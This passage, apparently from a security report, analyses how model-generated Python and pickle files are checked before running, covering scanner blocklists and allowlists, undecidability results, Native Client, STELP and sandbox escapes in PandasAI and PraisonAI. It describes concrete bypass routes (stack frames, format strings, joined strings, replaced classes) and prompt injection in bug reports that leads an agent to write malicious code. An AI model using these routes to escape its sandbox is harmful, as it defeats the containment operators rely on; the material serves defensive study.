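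The loaders were hard to fix because some people depend on the behaviour. The maintainers of Keras, a library for building models, removed one of the paths. TorchServe's maintainers replied that theirs was an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one path in its NeMo toolkit but put off closing another for a year, saying it couldn't fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable".

### What carries over to generated Python

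The gadgets also work in Python source, since they are ordinary functions in libraries that data-analysis programs routinely import. A Python program can use them more easily than a pickle can. Pickle has no dot operator, so an attacker who wants an object's method normally needs the function `getattr`, which the scanners block. Four of the 133 gadgets are useful only as substitutes for `getattr`, and a Python program doesn't need them because it can get the method with a dot.

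Attacks that hide code in a loaded file mostly don't apply to generated code, because the tool that runs it already has the program as plain text and can check it first. The exception is a generated program that loads a pickle itself, for example with pandas' `read_pickle`. Loading a pickle can run code stored inside it, so a scanner that allows the call also allows code it hasn't checked.

The 89% also can't be applied to a source code scanner, because the scanner has a different list and its attackers have less control. Someone who uploads a pickle chooses every instruction in it, while someone who plants a comment in the shop's orders has to get the model to write the call.

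### One allowlist for each library

Write D(f) for everything a function f can do under some choice of arguments, including what it does through other functions, and F for the set of forbidden operations. A blocklist B is adequate only if

D(f) ∩ F = ∅ for every f that is not in B

and an allowlist A only if

D(f) ∩ F = ∅ for every f in A.

Someone has to verify the condition for both a blocklist and an allowlist. For a blocklist, they must examine every function that a program could import, and the libraries that Liu and colleagues searched contain tens of thousands. An allowlist may have only a few dozen entries, but harmless files or programs may need functions that aren't on it.

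PyTorch's weights-only loader relies on a fixed allowlist. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickles, and found that the loader would refuse at least one model in 15.4% of them. Some libraries respond by switching the loader off. Users of one such library, the text-analysis tool flair, then have to rely on scanners.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, derives an allowlist for each library from that library's source code. It starts from the class of object that the file should contain. If the class has its own method for rebuilding a saved object, PickleBall permits the function that this method names, then examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise it permits the class itself, then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this until it finds no new classes, which takes a median of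 14 seconds per library.

PickleBall's policy lists the names a file may import separately from the names it may call. For the 16 tested libraries, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 entries and the call lists had 61 to 64. Real models called 2 to 11 functions, so even the call lists allow more than the models needed. When a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object that raises an error only if the program uses it. This lets a model load even if, for example, its file contains leftover training records that the program never uses.

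The team compared PickleBall with three other tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | blocklist of names | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | blocklist of system calls, applied while the file loads | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | one fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | an allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

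(The figure of 16 for ModelScan is uncertain, because the paper also states that ModelScan raised no false alarms.)

Both allowlists stopped every malicious model, but PickleBall wrongly rejected about half as many harmless ones. It still rejected one in five, which is a lot, but the rejections were uneven. PickleBall accepted every model from 11 of the 16 libraries, and 44 of its 51 rejections were of image-recognition models from two related libraries. The team traces these 44 to inconsistent naming. For instance, the policy might list a class as `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the saved file calls it `models.common.Conv`, so PickleBall would reject a harmless class that it had permitted under another name.

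The share of models an allowlist rejects therefore depends heavily on how well the list fits those models. The weights-only loader rejected 37.7% of these models, which the team had picked from libraries that define their own classes. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, ran the same loader on 3,000 popular text-generation models, and it rejected only 54, or 1.8%. Fickling, a scanner with a different allowlist, flagged 2,834 of the same 3,000 models.

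The shop is in a better position than any of these tools because it doesn't have to accept files from thousands of strangers who used different libraries. If an allowlist rejects a program, the model can usually write another with the permitted functions, though nobody in these studies measured how often that works. Saving models in a format such as SafeTensors avoids having to decide which functions to allow, because the format stores only the model's numbers and has no instruction for calling a function.

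### The same name for a different function

An allowlist of names is reliable only if each name still refers to the code that was approved. Python lets a program reassign names inside imported modules. After a program runs `math.floor = len`, the call `math.floor("abc")` returns 3, and if the tool reuses the same interpreter, the change persists into the next program. Kellas and colleagues anticipated a related trick, in which a pickle takes a function that it may import but not call and relabels it with the name of one that it may call. PickleBall therefore blocks files from changing those labels.

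Pradhan and colleagues wrote three kinds of malicious pickle. The first calls a function from an obscure PyPI package that can execute code, and the second calls a module that comes with the model. Both use names that the scanners' blocklists don't contain. The third uses a name from the allowlists, that of Python's standard `OrderedDict` class. The victim has previously installed a package that replaces this class with a version that also executes any text it receives. The name in the file still matches the allowlist, but it no longer refers to the standard class.

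The team tested 1,000 files of each kind with five open-source tools. They also retested 57 of PickleCloak's gadget files on newer versions of the scanners, which gives some idea of how much better the scanners had become at detecting such files.

| Tool | PyPI package (of 1,000) | Accompanying module (of 1,000) | Replaced class (of 1,000) | PickleCloak gadgets (of 57) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
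|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 57 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 57 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 45 | 0 |

Files with the replaced class evaded detection 63% of the time on average across five tools, but the tools' results varied so much that the average doesn't describe any of them. The two blocklist scanners missed every file. Fickling flagged every file, but it also flagged nearly every harmless model, so its alarms mean little. The weights-only loader's detections fell from 1,000 out of 1,000 to 39, and to none once the team had moved the payload to a different place in the file.

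The team also tested five more scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploads, bringing the total to ten, but used only a handful of sample files for these. None of the five flagged the basic samples with the replaced class. Hugging Face's own scanner marked the samples of the other two kinds as suspicious because their names weren't on its allowlist.

The attack's practical importance is limited because the victim must install the attacker's package. Malicious packages commonly run their code at installation (see the `setup.py` figures in the previous section), so an attacker whose package is installed may not need the pickle. Pradhan and colleagues reply that model pages often tell users to install packages, although they found only 31 files listing such packages among the 3,000 most popular text-generation repositories. They propose that loaders check whether modules on the allowlist have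 been tampered with. For generated code, the shop could get much the same protection by installing the libraries itself and preventing programs from adding or changing any.

The gadget column shows that blocklists catch up slowly. Liu and colleagues had reported their findings to the scanners' makers, and Protect AI updated its online service in response. Yet the newer PickleScan caught only seven of the 57 gadget files, and ModelScan caught none. The weights-only loader rejected all 57 without anyone having to add gadgets to a list.

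Neither study shows whether an attacker could do harm using only genuine functions from a good allowlist. Kellas and colleagues say they know of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, but they don't rule one out, because PickleBall doesn't control the order in which a file calls permitted functions or the arguments it gives them. PickleBall's perfect score against 84 malicious models doesn't rule out such an attack either, because none of those models was written to defeat it.

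### Generated code in an analytics tool

The analytics tool that NVIDIA's red team broke into was built around a third-party library called PandasAI. Before running a generated program, PandasAI sanitised it with checks meant to keep out dangerous operations. The red team got past these checks by calling functions from untrusted libraries that the trusted libraries had imported, as with `glob.os.listdir` in the shop's example.

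The attack began with an ordinary-looking request, which had to get past a prompt restricting the topics users could ask about and then induce the model to return the attacker's code instead of an analysis. Encoded strings hid some of the names from the filter. One demonstration first added an entry to a list of permitted attributes, which was an ordinary Python object within the generated code's reach. A list that the generated code can change fails Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof, however carefully its entries were chosen.

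The repairs took a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a fix for NVIDIA's demonstration within three weeks. In November, five days after the maintainers confirmed that the fix worked, NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that bypassed it. The flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025.

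PandasAI's maintainers then added an agent that uses a language model to judge whether a program is safe, but NVIDIA considers this check still open to bypasses. The maintainers also released an extension that runs the generated code in a separate container. A program there that reaches `os` through a library can still call any function it finds, but the main application's files and credentials are outside the container.

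## What a check before execution can decide

The checks described so far failed because their makers left something out, such as an encoding, a library function or a route from one module to another. Nobody can build a checker that correctly decides for every program whether it ever opens a network connection, and the proof takes only a few lines. But the proof doesn't rule out a checker that never lets a harmful program through.

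### A program that contradicts its checker

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave the argument for the question of whether a program is a virus, and it works just as well for connections. Suppose someone has written `opens_connection`, a function that reads the text of any program, always finishes and always answers correctly. Then anyone can write the following program and include a copy of the function in it:

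```text
if opens_connection(the text of this program):
    print "done"
else:
    open a connection
```

If the function returns yes, the program prints a word and stops without opening a connection. If the function returns no, the program opens a connection. Either answer is wrong, and the function has to return one of them, so it can't always be correct.

A checker can't reliably refuse every program that contains a copy of the checker, because the copy might be disguised, and Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. Programs that don't use the checker can be just as hard to judge. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and open a connection if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To judge it, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been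 trying to prove since 1742.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones, which have the same answer for all programs. It doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written, such as whether it contains the word `socket`.

Cohen pointed out that a virus can be written to get around any given detection scheme, but that each virus can still be detected by some scheme. He suggested tolerating some false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise argues that the impossibility means people have to redefine the problem. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, redefined it by asking about the risk of a security hazard, which a procedure can decide for a large class of program behaviours.

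### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if every program it accepts obeys the policy. It is complete if it accepts every program that obeys the policy. Write A(p) for "the checker accepts program p" and P(p) for "p obeys the policy":

sound: A(p) ⇒ P(p) for every p

complete: P(p) ⇒ A(p) for every p

Cohen's argument shows that no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for the policy "never opens a connection". Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

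The table shows the results of applying two more useful checkers to four versions of the shop's program. The blocklist rejects any program whose syntax tree contains a call that opens a connection. The allowlist accepts only listed functions and refuses any function name that the program computes.

| Program | Opens a connection? | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the sales | no | accepts | accepts |
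| Adds up the sales, and contains an unused function that would open a connection | no | rejects | rejects |
| Adds up the sales, but computes the name `sum` | no | accepts | rejects |
| Computes the name of a function that opens a connection, and calls it | yes | accepts | rejects |

The blocklist is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the fourth program and rejects the second. The allowlist is sound if no function on it can be made to open a connection, the condition from the previous section. But it rejects two harmless programs, which the model would have to rewrite.

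The definition of soundness covers every program that anyone could write, so showing that a checker is sound takes a proof.

### What checking, monitoring and rewriting can enforce

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) works out which policies a defender can enforce by checking a program before it runs, by monitoring it as it runs, and by rewriting it. The paper models a program as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The enforcement mechanism can't see the program's input until the program reads it, and the program records every action the mechanism can observe on a separate tape.

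A static check can enforce exactly those policies that some procedure can decide for every program in finite time. One such policy is "finishes within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so the checker can simulate it on every input of that length. A time limit would make "opens no connection" decidable in the same way, but this isn't practical because even 100 bytes of input give 256¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹, cases to try.

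If a program can run without a time limit, deciding whether it will ever perform a forbidden action is as hard as the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. A static check must therefore enforce a stricter policy that it can decide, and so it rejects some harmless programs. A runtime monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do, because it can stop the program just before the forbidden action.

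In principle, a monitor can enforce everything a static check can, because it could run the same check when the program starts. Hamlen and colleagues still see practical reasons to check beforehand. A static check doesn't slow the program down, and it finds the problem before the program has done anything. If a monitor stops the shop's program halfway through updating a file, somebody has to repair the file.

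A monitor must also be able to act in time to prevent a violation. In a 2006 paper, Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next program. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor can detect the violation, but two programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the signal whether the first program will use the resource again, which is undecidable. Earlier theory had counted the rule against such reuse as enforceable by a monitor, and the 2006 paper corrected that error.

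A rewriter R turns each program p into a new program R(p) before it runs. It has to meet two conditions:

P(R(p)) for every p

P(p) ⇒ R(p) is equivalent to p

The rewritten program always obeys the policy, and it behaves as the original did if the original already obeyed. Suppose the shop's folder contains a payroll file, and the policy is that a generated program must behave exactly as it would if that file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour in two situations, and no procedure can always do that. A rewriter can enforce it without checking whether the program would react to the file, by replacing `os.listdir` with a version that leaves the file out of the list. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can.

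| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Never performs a given forbidden action | only a stricter version | yes | yes |
| Behaves as if a secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| Finishes on at least one input | no | no | no |

These results assume that the enforcement mechanism can detect every relevant action. A Python rewriter that replaces `os.listdir` but overlooks `glob.glob` doesn't enforce the policy, even if the policy is enforceable in theory. Hamlen and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, which no amount of computing power can fix.

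### Constants that an analyser can't work out

Few people write programs that contradict their checker or search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture. But Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, showed that an attacker can automatically make ordinary programs very hard to analyse. They used opaque constants, which are fixed numbers that a program computes so indirectly that an analyser can't determine their values.

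A simple version of the obfuscation runs a loop 32 times, each time changing a number in one of two ways depending on a random bit. The obfuscator chooses the changes so that some bits come out the same either way, and two final operations set the remaining bits. The result is always the same number, but the possibilities an analyser has to follow double with each round, up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

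The stronger version uses a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true. The obfuscator picks a formula that no combination of true and false values can satisfy. The program fills in random values, tests the formula and always gets "false", which gives it one known bit. To be certain of that bit, an analyser must prove that no combination satisfies the formula. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for every formula, although many individual formulas are easy.

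Moser and colleagues used these constants to hide the destinations of jumps and the locations of data in three computer worms. They then tested four commercial virus scanners that had all recognised the original worms. Two scanners missed all three modified worms, and the other two missed one each. The two that did better relied partly on matching bytes in the worms' data, which the obfuscator had not changed.

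A research detector that looked for behaviour instead of fixed bytes also missed all three. It searched for programs that look up their own file name and then copy that file somewhere else. It had to identify which system functions the program called and whether both calls used the same file name, but the opaque constants hid both pieces of information.

Three worms are a small sample, and virus scanners have changed a lot since 2007. The measurements of overhead are more useful. With the simple constants, obfuscation increased the code size of Linux programs by 237% on average, and compute-heavy programs took about 50% longer to run. The large formulas sometimes made the code 30 times bigger. Moser and colleagues doubt that a malware author would mind, and they recommend analysing programs as they run, because most of these disguises don't work against that kind of analysis.

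Opaque constants defeat checkers that accept whatever they can't recognise as harmful, but they don't get a harmful program past a sound checker, which rejects a program when it can't determine where a jump goes. But ordinary machine code is full of such jumps. For example, a function returns by jumping to wherever it was called from, which can be different each time. A checker that rejected every jump it couldn't resolve would reject nearly all useful programs.

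### Native Client's validator

Google's Native Client avoided this problem by redefining an acceptable program as one that follows a set of rules, which a validator checks before the code runs. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (*Native Client*, 2009) designed it to let a browser run machine code from any website, for instance to edit photos or simulate physics at full speed.

The code is for x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. It's a bit like the word "notable", which contains "table" if you start at the third letter and "able" if you start at the fourth. An attacker can hide a forbidden instruction inside a harmless one and then jump into the middle of it. Native Client's main rules prevent this:

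- the code can't change once it is in memory;
- no instruction crosses a boundary between 32-byte blocks;
- a decoder that starts at the first byte and reads straight through finds every valid instruction;
- a jump to a fixed address must land on one of those instructions;
- a jump to a computed address must come immediately after an instruction that rounds the address down to a multiple of 32.

If a program computes the address 1,000, for example, the rounding changes it to 992, where a block begins. No instruction crosses a block boundary, so every block begins with a whole instruction that the validator has already inspected.

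Yee and colleagues use this to prove that a program can never reach an instruction that the validator hasn't inspected. The processor can get from one instruction to the next in only three ways. It can continue to the following instruction, which the decoder has found, jump to a fixed address, which the validator has looked up, or jump to a computed address, which the rounding has moved to the start of a block. The validator doesn't have to determine where a computed jump goes, so an attacker gains nothing by using an opaque constant. The validator only has to check that the rounding instruction is there, which depends on how the program is written.

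The validator forbids instructions that call the operating system, among other instructions. The processor's memory hardware confines the program to its own 256 MB region, and the program has to call a trusted runtime supplied by Google to do anything outside it. The runtime has no function for opening a network connection, so an accepted program can't connect directly, and the validator doesn't have to predict whether it will try. The program can still reach the network through the web page's JavaScript, under the browser's usual restrictions.

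The validator has fewer than 600 C statements, so it comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse a monitor completely. It checks about 30 MB of code per second. The compiler that inserts the rounding instructions is much larger, but it isn't part of the trusted computing base, because the validator rejects the program if the compiler breaks a rule.

On a standard set of 16 benchmarks, the rules slowed programs by about 5% on average and 13% at worst, and made them between 2% and 58% larger. Developers also had to recompile their software with the modified compiler, because the validator would reject an ordinary program even if it was harmless.

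The proof covers the design, but the code that implements it can still be wrong. Early tests with randomly altered programs exposed critical defects in the implementation, though later tests found no more. Some permitted combinations of bytes also froze the machine until someone switched it off and on, and faults in the processor may have been the cause. Google responded by allowing only combinations with a known use. Yee and colleagues also put a second sandbox around the first to intercept system calls in case the validator or the runtime fails. WebAssembly, a later format for compiled code, also has a validation step.

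### STELP's subset of Python

*STELP*, a January 2026 paper from the bank Capital One, applies a similar idea to generated Python. Its system parses a program into a syntax tree and rejects it if the tree contains anything outside a configured subset of the language. If the program passes, STELP walks through the tree and executes each statement with its own code, rather than handing the whole program to Python. That code checks function calls as they happen and limits time and repetition.

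The configuration the team tested permits 25 built-in functions and eight standard libraries, including `math` and `random`. It stops a loop after 100,000 iterations and a program after 200 milliseconds. It would reject the shop's program because neither `open` nor `csv` is on the list. The shop could add both to the list, or write a function that returns the sales and register it as a tool, which STELP can call through a separate proxy.

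No checker can recognise every endless loop. This configuration therefore refuses all loops that begin with `while True`, including harmless ones that end on their own, and relies on the limits to stop other endless loops.

To test the system, the team had the language model Llama 3.3 70B insert 12 kinds of flaw into 164 short programs from HumanEval, a collection of programming exercises. After people removed the bad examples, 470 unsafe programs remained.

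| Tool | Unsafe programs blocked | Safe programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |
| CodeShield | 68% | 93% |

The test was harder for CodeShield, Meta's scanner for generated code, than for STELP. The paper lists CodeShield as covering only two of the 12 kinds of flaw. The team had fitted STELP to the test by giving it the minimum permissions that the 164 safe programs needed and then tuning it a little further. The 98.1% is therefore weak evidence of how many new programs STELP would accept.

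STELP blocked 311 of the 470 unsafe programs because they called a function that wasn't on the list, 70 because of `while True`, and 22 because of a forbidden import. Another 30 stopped with errors such as a missing key or a division by zero, which ordinary Python would probably have raised as well.

In a separate test, STELP gave the right output for all 361 programs that the team had selected as compatible with its configuration. Across 262 programs, the median increase in running time was 0.19 milliseconds, the mean was 4.93 milliseconds, and the maximum was 520 milliseconds. Loops slowed down the most.

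How often a model can repair a rejected program matters a lot for any strict allowlist. With feedback from STELP, Llama 3.3 70B produced an acceptable version of 90.2% of the samples in under two retries. About 8% needed more than ten, mostly because the model couldn't solve the underlying exercise.

STELP can still stop a program too late. In one of the paper's examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds an entry to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the program only at the last step, after the database has changed.

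STELP also lacks the kind of proof that Native Client has. Its permitted libraries are ordinary Python modules that import other modules, so its safety depends on its own code catching every route from a permitted object to a forbidden one. The tests don't show whether it does, because they included no adaptive adversary. Llama generated the unsafe programs to contain particular flaws, and nobody reports studying STELP's rules and trying to get a program past them.

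## Restricting names inside the interpreter

STELP's developers wrote their own code to execute each statement. It is much easier to let Python run the program as usual and take the dangerous functions away beforehand. This is name restriction, and a basic version takes two lines:

```python
allowed = {"print": print, "sum": sum, "float": float}
exec(generated_code, {"__builtins__": allowed})
```

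`exec` runs a string as Python code. Python normally looks up `open` and other built-in functions in a table with more than 100 entries. Here the host, the application that runs the generated code, supplies a table with only three. If the generated code calls `open`, the call fails because the name isn't defined. An `import` statement fails too, because it calls a built-in function named `__import__`, which the new table lacks. The host can add its own `__import__`, for example one that loads only `csv`.

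The shop's program also has to open the sales file, so the host would add a substitute for `open` that works only on `sales.csv`. Most products also restrict attributes. Python objects have many attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, such as `__class__`, and these expose the interpreter's inner workings. The host can look for such names in the syntax tree before the program runs, supply a version of `getattr` that rejects them, or do both.

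The process still has all the manager's ambient authority, though, and the real `open` is still in memory because the host needs it.

### Objects that lead to other objects

Every value in Python is an object, and objects hold references to other objects. Python has no truly private attributes, as the security company Checkmarx points out in *The Glass Sandbox*, so code that has one object can follow its references to others that nobody gave it. Three routes come up again and again:

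```text
any value      → its class → the class all others derive from → every class loaded so far
a function     → the global variables of its file → the modules that file imported
a caught error → the place it happened → a stack frame → the caller's variables
```

A stack frame is Python's record of a function call in progress, including the function's variables and the call that led to it. Debuggers and error reports depend on these records, so Python can't simply remove them.

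The routes form a graph. Write x → y if code that has object x can get object y in one step. Let S be the set of objects that the program starts with, R(S) the set it can reach from them in any number of steps, and F the set of forbidden objects. Name restriction works only if

R(S) ∩ F = ∅

Deleting the name `open` removes that function from S, the set of objects the code can name directly. But `open` stays in R(S), the set of objects reachable from S, if any path from the remaining objects leads to it.

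The shop's substitute for `open` creates such a path if the host's programmer writes it as an ordinary Python function. The substitute has to call the real `open`, so it holds a reference to the table that contains the real function. Generated code that receives the substitute can follow that reference to the real `open`, which the host had withheld.

Code can get around a restriction on names even when almost no names are permitted. The `eval` function in pandas, the data-analysis library, evaluates an expression and lets the caller choose which variables it may use. Checkmarx's demonstration permitted only two numbers and pandas itself, and the malicious expression used none of them. It started from an empty tuple, `()`, which can be written without using a name, and went through the tuple's class to reach a function that runs shell commands. When Checkmarx reported this, the pandas maintainers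 replied that they had never designed `eval` as a safe sandbox for untrusted input.

R(S) also depends on what else the process has loaded, since each library adds classes and modules to the graph. A restricted interpreter might therefore block an attack when tested without other libraries but fail to block the same attack in a product that loads dozens of them.

Blocking an attribute name removes every arrow with that label. To be safe, the host must break every path from S to F, and it must also block every operation that can follow a given arrow. Python can read the same attribute with a dot, with `getattr`, with an inherited method, or from inside a formatted string. Checkmarx adds that new versions of Python bring new behaviour, so a complete list may not stay complete. The company sells a scanner that flags this kind of code, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but people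 with no commercial interest reached the same conclusion long before.

### Python's own attempts

Python once came with a sandbox of this kind. Its `rexec` module ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions and modules, and `Bastion` wrapped an object so that code could use only chosen attributes. Python 2.2 introduced a new class system, which gave code new ways to escape the sandbox. Nobody had the time or interest to block them, so the developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3, released in 2003, and later removed them.

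Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, spent three years on a successor called pysandbox. In November 2013 he told the other developers that it was broken by design, because Python's introspection features offered too many ways to escape. His countermeasures also blocked basic operations such as deleting a dictionary entry, and he thought the sandbox impractical for anything much more complex than arithmetic. He concluded that the sandbox has to go around Python, not inside it.

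RestrictedPython, a rewriter of the kind described in the previous section, grew out of the Zope web framework and is still in use. It turns an expression such as `order.total` into a call to a guard function that the host supplies, and it rejects names that begin with an underscore. Its maintainers describe it in the documentation as a tool for building a restricted environment, not as a sandbox. In 2023 they closed two ways around its restrictions, one through stack frames and the other through formatted strings.

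Python 3.8 added audit hooks, functions that the interpreter calls when a program does something notable, such as opening a file. They are meant to detect misuse, not prevent it. PEP 578, Steve Dower's proposal for the hooks, warns that every earlier attempt to sandbox Python from within had failed. Dower explains that the interpreter itself needs the dangerous functions. For example, it has to compile text into runnable code whenever it imports a module from source. Removing that ability would break imports, and if any of it remains, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

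OpenAI's code for running the HumanEval exercises disables functions such as those for deleting files and killing processes before it tests a model's answer. A comment in the code warns that this guard is "NOT a security sandbox" and that nobody should blindly run untrusted code outside one.

### PraisonAI

Despite this history, developers of AI tools have built the same kind of sandbox again. PraisonAI, an open-source system for running teams of AI agents, has an `execute_code` tool that runs Python written by a model. According to its documentation, the tool had three layers of defence: a check of the syntax tree, a search of the text for forbidden patterns, and a reduced table of built-in functions. All three restrict names, so they tend to share weaknesses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3533* (2026) also reports that the text search was off in the default mode.

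By default, PraisonAI runs generated code in a second Python process. This keeps the code out of the main application's memory, but the new process runs with the same user's permissions and no filter on its system calls. Only the restrictions on names therefore protect the machine from the code.

Between 1 April and 18 June 2026, a period of 11 weeks, researchers got past these restrictions in five different ways.

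| Advisory | Published | Assumption that failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34938 | 1 April | An object that counts as a string behaves like an ordinary string | praisonaiagents 1.5.90 |
| CVE-2026-39888 | 8 April | The default mode blocks the same attributes as the other mode | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 |
| CVE-2026-40158 | 10 April | A program reads forbidden attributes only with a dot | PraisonAI 4.5.128 |
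| CVE-2026-47392 | 29 May | A permitted built-in function doesn't lead to forbidden ones | praisonaiagents 1.6.40 |
| GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9 | 18 June | Every attribute that a program reads passes through one of the checks | praisonaiagents 1.6.59 |

(The project numbers its main package and its agent library separately. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47392*, PraisonAI 4.6.40 corresponds to praisonaiagents 1.6.40.)

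GitLab's *CVE-2026-34938* (2026) describes a flaw in the guarded `getattr`. The guard checked whether a name was forbidden by calling the name's own `startswith` method, which tests whether a string begins with certain characters. But Python lets a program define its own string type with any `startswith` method, including one that always returns "false", and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-484* (2026) notes that the guard accepted any such type. The guard therefore relied on a result from the attacker's code. This violates Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, as PandasAI's editable list did.

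A week later, the problem was that PraisonAI had two blocklists, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-39888* (2026) compares. The list for code run directly in the application's process had more than 30 attribute names, but the list for the default mode had only 11. Four of the missing names lead from a caught error through stack frames to the full table of built-in functions. An attacker could take `exec` from that table, store it under a harmless name, and call it. Repairing the guarded `getattr` had not prevented this attack, because the attack never used it.

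The longer list also failed, two days later. *CVE-2026-40158*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, concerns the mode with more than 30 names. The check applied the list only to attributes written after a dot. A program could pass a forbidden name as a string to a method that looks up attributes, and the name then appeared in the syntax tree as a Constant, like `"listdir"` in the earlier `getattr` example. Adding names to the list couldn't have fixed this, because the name the attacker used was already on it.

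By version 1.6.37 the check searched strings too. PT Security's *PT-2026-45051* (2026) lists the gaps that remained:

- Built-in functions, even one as ordinary as `print`, have an attribute that leads back to the module containing all the built-in functions, and this attribute wasn't on the blocklist.
- The function `vars`, which returns an object's attributes as a dictionary, wasn't on the list of forbidden calls.
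- The check for forbidden calls covered only a plain name followed by parentheses. It missed a function that the program reached through an attribute or took from a dictionary.
- The search of strings covered only complete ones, so a forbidden name that the program joined from pieces got through.

Together these let generated code run any command on the machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) reports that the bypass still worked after all three earlier flaws were patched. In response, the maintainers added the missing attribute to the blocklist. The researcher's report had also recommended checking for strings that a program joins together, and the June bypass used joined strings again.

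It combined joined strings with Python's string formatting, which can read attributes. A harmless example is

```python
from datetime import date
"{0.year}".format(date(2026, 1, 31))
```

which produces `2026`. The program has read the date's `year` attribute, but the syntax tree contains no Attribute node for `year`, and the program hasn't called `getattr`. The interpreter's own C code does the lookup, and PraisonAI's guarded `getattr` covered only lookups from Python code. GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) concludes that a program could read every attribute on the blocklist this way. RestrictedPython's maintainers had dealt with the same feature three years earlier.

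The June flaw is less serious than the others because formatting converts values to text, so it can reveal a password stored in a variable but doesn't give the program a function to call. Its severity score was 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.9 or 10 for three of the others. Kai Aizen, who reported the flaw, didn't claim to have found a way to run commands with it, but estimated that such a method would raise the score to about 8.8. The flaw has since received the identifier CVE-2026-57120, according to PT Security's *PT-2026-61774* (2026).

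Aizen suggested three repairs, and the problems with two of them show how hard it is to patch such a sandbox. One was to add `format` to the forbidden calls. This would also block harmless formatting, such as printing the shop's total with two decimal places, although the model could use f-strings instead, whose attributes do appear in the syntax tree. It would work only if the check covered methods, as in `text.format(...)`, and in version 1.6.37 it didn't. Another was to replace the name `str` with a safer string type that refuses to look up internal attributes. On its own, this would not stop his demonstration, because a string written in quotation marks always has Python's original string type, whatever `str` refers to. The third was to stop claiming that the restrictions provide security and tell users to run the process in a real sandbox.

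Each patch deleted one arrow from the graph, or blocked one way of following an arrow, and the next researcher used another. The researcher quoted by PT Security calls blocklist-based Python sandboxes "fundamentally insecure" and writes that each patch introduces a new opportunity for a bypass, but the routes used here were part of Python before PraisonAI existed. The patches left open the routes through stack frames, string formatting and the attributes of built-in functions, and probably others that nobody has reported.

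PraisonAI also normally required a person to approve each use of `execute_code`. But OSV lists several situations in which the project's own software turned approval off, including its fully automatic mode and the workflow that sorts bug reports on its own code repository. In those situations, a sentence in a bug report or web page could lead the model to write the malicious program, which would run without anyone seeing it.

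Other parts of PraisonAI's sandboxing failed for simpler reasons. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34955* (2026), a separate sandbox for shell commands used a blocklist of text patterns that omitted the shells `sh` and `bash`, so a program could start a shell and give it the forbidden command. OSV's *CVE-2026-60085* (2026) describes a version that did not enforce any of its configured restrictions on commands, paths and imports.

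PraisonAI also offered a sandbox that moved the boundary out of Python by using Landlock, a Linux feature with which the kernel limits what a process can access. GitLab found that if Landlock wasn't available, PraisonAI silently ran the code in the ordinary second process instead, which put the boundary back in Python. A user who had switched off network access would get no warning that the program could still connect. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the tool should have refused to run the code.

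### smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building agents that act by writing Python, is more carefully designed. The *smolagents documentation* explains that its local interpreter, like STELP, loads the syntax tree and carries out each operation with its own code. The interpreter allows only the imports the user has listed, limits how much the program can do, and performs only operations its developers have defined. This should make it easier to check every access, because attributes after a dot go through the interpreter's own code and attackers can't use them to bypass it, as they did with PraisonAI.

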